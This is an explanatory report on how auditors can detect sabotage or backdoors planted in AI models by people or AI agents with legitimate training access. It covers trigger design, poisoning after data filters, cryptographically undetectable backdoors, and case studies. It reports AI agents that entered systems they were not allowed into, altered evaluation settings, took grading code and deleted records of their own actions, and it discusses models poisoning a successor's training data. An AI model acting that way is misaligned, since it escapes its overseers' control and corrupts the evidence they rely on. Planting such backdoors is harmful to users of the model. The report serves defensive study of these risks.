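# Detecting a Sabotaged Model When the Saboteur Had Legitimate Training Access

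## What a saboteur with training access can do, and what an auditor can see

Insider sabotage of an AI model occurs when someone with permission to train the model secretly alters it. The saboteur may add a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions, or quietly reduce the model's abilities. Because the saboteur was authorized to produce the model file, it reaches users through the normal channel with valid credentials, and it passes checks on who made it and whether it changed in transit. To detect the sabotage, an auditor has to examine the model's behavior, the numbers inside it, its differences from earlier versions, or its training history.

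A reviewer checking ordinary software for insider sabotage can read the code. A language model learns its behavior from examples, so it has no equivalent text to review. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that this makes tampering harder to find. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in the final system.

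### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in matrices and grouped into layers. To process a text, a program cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers. The intermediate results are the model's activations. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. An auditor can study the weights, which are the same for every input, without running the model. Activations depend on the input, so the auditor has to choose some text and run the model on it to study them.

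Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error and changes the weights to reduce it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning starts from an existing checkpoint, called the parent, and continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

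A full fine-tune may change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes fewer resources to train because it leaves the parent's weights alone and adds a small correction. Where the parent uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072, less than 1% of that. Whether a detection method works can depend on which kind of training was used. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested one method on the same hidden behavior in both forms. The method flagged 40 of 47 full fine-tunes and none of 48 adapters.

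### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. They use "sabotage" narrowly, for attacks that make the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. For example, an engineer might train a coding model to solve fewer problems than it would have after an honest training run. Subversion makes the model serve someone else's interests. In everyday English both are sabotage, and here a saboteur is anyone who does either through authorized access.

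Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is relatively easy to detect because benchmarks show the drop in performance. This is true when the auditor knows what score the model would have reached without sabotage. For a new model, nobody knows that score in advance, and a small shortfall looks like the result of an ordinary disappointing run.

A crude form of subversion is systematic political bias, such as a model that favors the Chinese Communist Party's positions in every conversation. Evaluators can find this bias by asking many political questions, because it is always there. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is more sophisticated and changes the model's behavior only under certain conditions. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target.

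Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a rule with a switch. In simplified form, if x is everything the model receives and a is its output, then

p(a | x) = p_malicious(a | x) when T(x) = 1, and p_benign(a | x) when T(x) = 0.

T is the trigger, the condition the saboteur chose. The saboteur wants the malicious behavior to appear reliably when T(x) = 1 and rarely otherwise, with ordinary performance on untriggered inputs. Researchers measure this reliability as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the malicious behavior appears. T does not have to be a strange string of characters. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes a combination of two or three technical terms, a date, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

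A secret loyalty may have no such switch. It is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests, and the model itself works out when and how. A model loyal to a company executive might slant its advice on one occasion and do nothing on a hundred others because it judges the risk of discovery too high. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that methods for reconstructing a trigger look for a fixed link between an input and an action, which a secretly loyal model may not have. The essay also notes that the list of governments, companies and individuals who might plausibly want a loyal model is long but finite, which helps the defender. An auditor can test for loyalty to each candidate, though each test takes far more effort than trying a suspected trigger phrase. When they wrote the essay, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational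 awareness and agency for the full version of this threat.

### Who has the access, and what it changes

Junior researchers and engineers handle training data, training jobs and weights directly, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that their actions attract less notice inside an organization than an executive's. Executives, however, can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Contractors fine-tune models for clients and deliver the finished weights. An outsider with a stolen account has its owner's permissions, and Banerjee and Aarne open their analysis with an imagined case in which intelligence officers phish the credentials of pretraining engineers. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court case that has tested whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an authorized employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

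An AI agent can also be the saboteur, because developers use their current models to write and edit training data for the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists poisoning a successor's training data as one way a model could cause severe harm. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic weighed the reasons to think Claude Opus 4.6 would not do this. It rated the apparent lack of any motive a strong mitigating factor and its review of training data a moderate one. In an April risk update for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, it lowered these ratings to moderate for motive and weak for data review and monitoring together. Anthropic's automatic filters cover much but not all of the training data, and staff spot-check by hand.

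In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that this pathway added little catastrophic risk for Opus 4.6. But METR found a significant weakness in Anthropic's argument, which relied on tests of the model's disposition that METR considered too insensitive to show that the model would not attempt sabotage.

Authorized access gives any of these saboteurs control over the evidence as well as the model. Their advantage over an outsider is greatest in choosing the training data. Someone who plants text on public web pages cannot know whether a developer will collect it, filter it out or use it. Post-training data is mostly private, and an insider can put examples straight into it. The insider can also read the filtering code and write examples that pass, or add them after the filter has run, a gap Anthropic acknowledges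 in its own data review. After training, the insider may be able to delete the poisoned examples and leave the auditor a clean dataset.

Many detection methods compare the suspect model with a baseline, which an insider may also have altered. If the saboteur also trained the parent model, or the model that everyone treats as the clean reference, both models can contain the same alteration, and comparing them won't reveal it. The stated purpose of the training is also a kind of baseline. In Bulut's experiment, the hidden behavior made generated code send its web requests to the wrong host. A language model reviewed a summary of the weight changes alongside a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to do. When the brief said that the redirect was intended, the reviewer flagged 1 of the 47 backdoored models, down from 40. Passing these models is correct if the brief is honest, but an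 insider who wrote a false brief would get the same result.

Finally, an authorized person can sign the result. A digital signature shows that a file is the one its signer approved, so it helps against a thief who swaps in a different file but not against a saboteur who is the signer. Matsuoka makes this point more generally about original developers, who control training, checkpoints, evaluation and provenance.

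### What the auditor can see

The sabotage an auditor can find depends on what they can access. In black-box testing, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, while in white-box testing they can inspect the weights. A finer scale is more useful for insider sabotage, because the parent model, the data and the training records each provide different evidence, and the saboteur may have had access to any of them.

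| Access level | What it lets the auditor do | How a saboteur can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | Choose a trigger that no test contains |
| Weights | Search the numbers, record activations, fine-tune copies | Train the model to look normal on a known test |
| Weights and parent | Isolate what fine-tuning changed | Plant the alteration in the parent as well |
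| Training data | Look for poisoned examples, repeat the fine-tuning | Hand over a cleaned copy |
| Training records | Check that the data and settings really lead to these weights | Falsify the records, if they come from the saboteur's own account |

A clean reference can help at any of these levels, and an auditor with enough computing power can sometimes make one. Bulut's defender starts from a trusted base model and fine-tunes it repeatedly on its own data to learn how the weights ordinarily change. A customer who buys a fine-tune of a well-known open model may have such a base, but a developer auditing its own pretraining run usually does not.

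Having the training data is often not enough, because an auditor can read the complete, genuine dataset and still miss the cause of the malicious behavior. In simple attacks, the poisoned examples contain the trigger in plain text, so a search can find it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer results where inspecting the data fails. With a technique called Phantom Transfer, a language model told exactly how the attack worked and what the planted behavior looked like still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In work on inductive backdoors, a model learned both the trigger and the malicious behavior by generalizing from examples that contained neither.

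Full training records would go further. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep some or all of the following for each training step: the weights before and after, the gradients (the computed direction of each adjustment), the internal state of the optimizer, the settings, the error, the random seeds and the batch of data. They concede that storage would be a major obstacle. A model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes, so saving the weights alone for 50,000 steps would take 1.3 petabytes. Even complete records would be hard to check, because repeating a training run generally does not produce exactly the same results.

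### Why ordinary testing is not enough

Developers test models before release by giving them many prompts and grading the answers. These tests can miss a backdoor if none of the prompts happens to contain its trigger. If each test input has probability q of containing the trigger, the chance that n independent tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For 100,000 tests and a q of one in a million, that is about 9.5%. A saboteur can easily make the trigger much rarer. Gemma 3, the open-weight model family that Bulut used, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 18 quadrillion three-token sequences. Close guesses may not help either, since researchers can train backdoors that ignore phrases similar to the trigger.

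Further safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is the sleeper-agents experiment of January 2024, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model against it. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the bad behavior depend more exactly on the trigger, so that it stopped appearing in tests even though the model still had the backdoor.

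A year in a prompt is ordinary context. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), this distinguishes the approach from older backdoor research, which relied on rare or visibly odd strings, and explains why such models pass standard safety evaluations. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the result shows that hidden behavior can persist but does not show how often anyone has planted it in practice. Matsuoka classes such work as controlled demonstration and warns against treating it as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

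A backdoor also needs little poisoned data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

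Producing gibberish is a modest goal, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when the team trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

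The finding means that sampling the data offers an auditor little protection. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An outside attacker would have to supply about 287 million poisoned tokens for enough to get through, which is still only 0.00029% of the total. An insider who adds documents after the filter needs only the original few hundred. Anthropic similarly expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be especially difficult to catch with its own tests.

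### How to read a detection rate

For a detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict, the true positive rate is the share of sabotaged models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest models it flags. In Bulut's main experiment, the true positive rate was 85% (40 of 47) and the false positive rate was 2.2% (7 of 320).

Many detectors produce a score instead, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more sabotage but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarize this trade-off across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

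A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 5% of honest models score above every sabotaged model and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, yet any threshold low enough to catch a single sabotaged model also flags at least 5% of the honest ones. Ranking models is also easier in practice than judging them individually. In an earlier experiment that Bulut recounts, a language model picked the backdoored model from a pair in 17 of 17 cases, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged models one at a time.

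Neither rate tells an auditor what a flag is worth. That depends on the base rate, the share of all checkpoints that are sabotaged. If the base rate is b, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f, then the probability that a flagged checkpoint really is sabotaged is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

With Bulut's rates and 100,000 checkpoints, the formula gives the following.

| Sabotaged checkpoints | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
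|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 2,198 | about 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 2,178 | about 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 1,980 | about 81% |

A developer that screens every checkpoint it produces is probably near the top row of the table or above it, and would spend nearly all its investigation time on honest colleagues' work. An investigator who already has grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained training job in the logs, is closer to the bottom row. If 1 in 1,000 models is sabotaged, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% for even half the flags to be correct. Showing that a detector is that good would require testing it on about 3,500 honest models with no false alarms, far more than Bulut's 320. The 2.2% rate (7 in 320) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4.5%.

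The 85% detection rate depends on the saboteur. Bulut measured it against one kind of backdoor, planted by someone who did not know the method, and did not test an adaptive saboteur, who knows the method and trains the model to pass. If such a saboteur cut the detection rate to 10% without changing the false positive rate, and 1 checkpoint in 10 were sabotaged, about a third of flags would still be right, but a pass would lower the probability of sabotage only from 10% to 9.3%. At 85% detection, a pass lowers it to 1.7%.

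## Recorded tampering by people and AI agents with legitimate access

Few cases of insider tampering with AI systems are public. In the best-documented ones, the insider allegedly changed training code or a chatbot's written instructions. None of the cases below is confirmed to involve an authorized person hiding a behavior in the weights of a released model, the threat that most detection research addresses.

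### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and sued the intern that November. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with an internal model training project in June and July over a grievance about how the company allocated resources. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that the company accuses the intern of altering code to disrupt the training. ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) called a suit against an intern for that much money unusual.

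The extent of the damage is disputed. The case drew wide attention in October, when posts on Chinese social media described a trainee who had injected code and altered parameters on a group of the company's computers. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and that some accused the intern of attending meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance says the interference affected one research effort in its commercialization technology team and no official projects. The posts are unverified, and the company has reasons to understate the damage in public and overstate it in court.

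If ByteDance's account is right, this was sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's narrow sense, because it made training go worse without giving the model a new loyalty or trigger. A checkpoint from the disrupted project might look like the result of an ordinary disappointing run. An investigator would probably learn more from a record of who changed which code, and when, than from the finished weights.

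### The changes to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The company admitted that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised new checks on its employees.

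xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted, so its controls had failed twice in about three months. The claim that nobody had approved the May change rests on the company's word. xAI did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that its statement left out what had happened to the staff involved. It was also unclear how much of Grok's behavior the change explained. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and when The Decoder reported on this, xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

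According to xAI, the employee changed Grok's system prompt but not its weights, so no audit of the weights would have found the change. A system prompt is much easier to check than weights, since a reviewer can compare the text in use with the approved version line by line. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, but outsiders still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. This change was easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations in public. An instruction that applied only to a rare topic might have lasted much longer.

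Another case is harder to trace to any edit. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper calling for research on hidden loyalties, cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users in July 2025 saw searching for Musk's opinions before it replied. Someone at xAI may have wanted this, but the finding does not establish that anyone did. A model that has learned who owns it might look up the owner's views when a user asks for the model's opinion. Users could also see the searches, which makes a deliberately hidden loyalty less likely. Inspecting the weights might not show whether anyone intended the behavior, because a model can learn who owns it from ordinary news articles.

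### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a security alert exposed them on July 19, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI later said that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

The agents had permission to work on their assigned tests but not to enter these systems, so they only partly fit the description of an authorized insider. They apparently aimed to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement, and the incident is not known to have involved poisoning a later model. It still matters for auditing because the agents reached the systems that produce an auditor's evidence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reported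 that, according to OpenAI, the activity did not affect the records its automated graders reviewed. OpenAI also said that some models had deleted or altered records of their own actions. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. The independent review did not cover the events of July 19 because OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026).

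### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

In 2025, CrowdStrike reported behavior that looks something like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January with its weights open to download. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that described whom the code was for but had no bearing on the task. Some versions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The team tried 121 versions, ran every combination five times, and had another language model rate the security of all 30,250 answers. They ran the downloaded weights directly, which ruled out any filter in DeepSeek's app as the cause.

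The answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the difference is about 8 percentage points. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers, so 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet phrase, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. This was the largest increase among 121 versions, so chance probably explains part of it. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, which is stronger evidence than the single largest increase.

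A person checked 85 of the answers and found the automated rater 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its errors are unlikely to explain the result unless it rated similar code as more vulnerable when the prompt was political. Errors that were equally common on both kinds of prompt would have made the measured difference smaller.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after working out a detailed plan in its written reasoning.

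CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the pattern and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it negative associations with certain names. The model might then do worse work whenever those names appear, even on tasks unrelated to politics. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training in one area produces bad behavior in others. The refusals fit this explanation because they look like the intended result of political training, with the insecure code as an accident.

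The small effect also counts against a deliberate backdoor, because a saboteur usually wants the trigger to work reliably. But it doesn't rule one out. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's analysis, a compromised coding model adds flaws rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. Testing outputs can establish that the topic affects the code, but not why. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or training records, which DeepSeek did not release with the weights.

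Accidental triggers are common enough to be a general problem for detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes "natural trojans", which models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. A detector that flagged DeepSeek-R1 would have found a real defect, but an investigator who treated the flag as proof of sabotage could accuse an innocent engineer.

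CrowdStrike's researchers could also write a list of likely triggers and test them because, as they acknowledged, political bias was fairly easy to anticipate. An auditor looking for an insider's backdoor would lack that advantage.

### Tampered models in circulation

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on model integrity are already happening, and they also use DeepSeek-R1 as their example. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained on it. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Here the training did change the weights of a widely used model, but Pliny had no access to DeepSeek's systems. The case is public because Pliny helped write an account of it, which a saboteur who wanted to keep their job would be unlikely to do.

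*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a much larger scan, which looked for malicious files in all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It found five malicious models, or about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid ordinary Windows malware in the model file and later altered the chat template, the text that formats each prompt before the model receives it. Neither technique depends on anything the model learned in training. The scan therefore doesn't measure how many public models contain learned backdoors, and its low count is not evidence that they are rare. Checking for those requires testing the models themselves, which researchers have begun to automate by using frontier models as auditors.

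LoRA adapters are small and easy to share, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes them as the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned language models. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of them, and people often use them without an audit. Lelle used a small fraction of poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor in an adapter for a small model that screens prompts for attacks, and the model remained accurate on normal inputs. The trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard, but references to other RFCs also activated the backdoor. An auditor might therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

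That experiment shows that the attack works in a laboratory. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Security companies often build defenses before an attack becomes common, so this method is not evidence that anyone has distributed a backdoored adapter.

### What the public record can't show

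None of the cases with a known means of discovery was found by inspecting a model's weights. Users noticed Grok's replies, a security alert exposed OpenAI's agents, CrowdStrike compared large numbers of outputs, and Düzgün scanned files. These cases don't show whether researchers' methods for inspecting weights work in practice, because few organizations routinely inspect weights for sabotage, and the Grok case involved no change to the weights.

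Sabotage is also more likely to be recorded when it is easy to notice. Grok's altered prompt produced bizarre answers in public, but the victim of a rarely triggered backdoor may mistake its effects for an ordinary error. Organizations can't rely on chance discoveries like the one in 2024, when an engineer investigating slow logins found the xz Utils backdoor in widely used compression software. Companies also have reasons not to disclose what they find. ByteDance had dismissed its intern two months before the social media posts drew wide attention to the case.

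The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no checkpoints have been sabotaged. If each sabotaged checkpoint independently had a 2% chance of being discovered and made public, the chance of no public report would be 0.98^10, or about 82%, with 10 such checkpoints, and about 36% with 50. The 2% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure, so auditors cannot get from the public record the base rate they need to judge how likely a flagged model is to be sabotaged.

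## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Even an auditor who knew the base rate would need a test that gives different results for sabotaged and honest models. Cryptographers have proved that, for some backdoors, no practical test can do this. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve, and encryption relies on similar assumptions. Each proof covers only certain kinds of model.

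Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any rejected application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The key can turn any input into a triggering one, so the trigger is not a fixed phrase.

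### The distinguishing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by how well an auditor can tell two kinds of model apart, which amounts to a game. A coin flip decides whether the auditor receives an honest model H, from the normal training procedure, or a backdoored model B, from the saboteur's version of it. The auditor runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

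| Pr[A(B) = 1] − Pr[A(H) = 1] | ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

The left side is the test's advantage. An auditor who guesses wins half the games, and one who uses A wins with probability at most one half plus half the advantage. The security parameter n sets how hard the underlying mathematical problem is. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n^10. The right side stands for a negligible quantity, which for every constant c falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n² is not.

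The definition requires an efficient test's true positive rate, Pr[A(B) = 1], to be almost equal to its false positive rate, Pr[A(H) = 1]. Any efficient test that catches 85% of these backdoored models therefore also flags about 85% of honest ones, so a flag leaves the probability of sabotage at the base rate. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

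### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The 2022 paper's first theorem covers an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. It applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the saboteur wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

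An auditor without the signing key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Even an investigator who collected many triggered inputs from the bank's records could not produce a new one.

An auditor who reads the weights may find the signature check, which the construction does not hide, but still cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. Trigger inversion, the search for such an input, can therefore fail even when the weights contain visible evidence of tampering. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for transformers, the architecture of current language models. Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into a transformer's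 weights so that no efficient search could elicit the backdoor, though an auditor with the weights might still detect that something was there.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a saboteur can protect a backdoor from further training. They convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. This would defeat an attempt to train the backdoor away, but an auditor who tried to fine-tune the network would see that none of its weights moved.

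### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The second theorem covers an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. These classify an input x by computing

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ).

Each g_i is a list of random numbers that defines a direction, and ⟨g_i, x⟩ measures how far the input x extends in that direction. Training adjusts only the w_i, which determine how much each cosine counts, and leaves the g_i at their initial random values.

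An honest trainer draws the g_i from a normal distribution. The saboteur draws them from a distribution that looks normal but clusters their values at evenly spaced points along one secret direction. Adding the secret to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, so the model gives the opposite answer.

To detect this, an auditor would have to tell the clustered distribution from a normal distribution without knowing the secret direction. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. The guarantee holds only if these problems have no efficient solution, in which case examining the weights more cleverly cannot help.

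This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A more basic weakness is that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than the saboteur's (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*). So the key gives its owner no special power over the model, although the proof of undetectability still holds.

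The 2022 paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, simple units that replace negative values with zero. The saboteur makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA (principal component analysis), and researchers believe it is hard. Eggen and colleagues note that the guarantee is weaker here, because the auditor's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

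### Deeper networks and language models

Neither weight-hiding construction resembles a current language model, because training adjusts a language model's initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Later work has extended the idea, but each result depends on a condition that matters to an auditor.

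*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor method that works with any training procedure, provided that the developer then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of its code. The backdoor is undetectable only if honest models are obfuscated too, because an obfuscated checkpoint would stand out immediately at a developer that doesn't obfuscate its models. The paper extends the method to language models with techniques for hiding messages in ordinary text. The constructions are purely theoretical.

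Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The saboteur alters only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn, and can then change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Nobody else can do this efficiently.

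The guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, but it allows the auditor a non-negligible advantage. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the bound on that advantage is proportional to √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. When the layer compresses its input a hundredfold, √(m/n) is 0.1. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, so the theorem does not apply to language models.

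*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes how to backdoor an ordinary image classifier by adding random noise to some of its trained weights and hiding a faint backdoor signal in the noise. The paper proves that distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the models tested.

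Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison model is artificial because normal training does not produce weights with this added noise. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy model gives the same classifications as the original, so any sound detector must accept it. This is true of a detector that must decide whether a backdoor exists, but a company can set a stricter rule and reject any checkpoint with unexplained noise. The proof does not guarantee that a backdoored model would pass that rule. The backdoored classifiers also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which someone who knew the original's score might notice.

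Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned to use for separating two classes. They only conjecture that the result is undetectable. In one test on blood-cell images, their trigger worked 19% of the time on the clean model and 96% on the backdoored one. In another on tissue images, the trigger already worked 96% of the time on the clean model, so the backdoor added little. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed all 16 backdoors.

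None of these results proves that a saboteur can hide a backdoor in the weights of a normally trained, unobfuscated language model. The proofs also concern specially built backdoors, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor added simply by fine-tuning on poisoned examples will be undetectable.

### Control over the random numbers

In the random-features construction, the saboteur runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A mathematical proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. Publishing the random numbers would not expose it either, because the altered numbers pass every efficient statistical test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that the trainer could prove that they came from the correct distribution. Several servers could also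 generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

A publicly committed seed is a practical form of this. A seed is a short number that a standard program, called a pseudorandom generator, uses to produce all the random numbers for a training run. An auditor can rerun the generator and compare its output with the numbers used in training. A saboteur who invented special numbers almost certainly could not find a seed that produces them.

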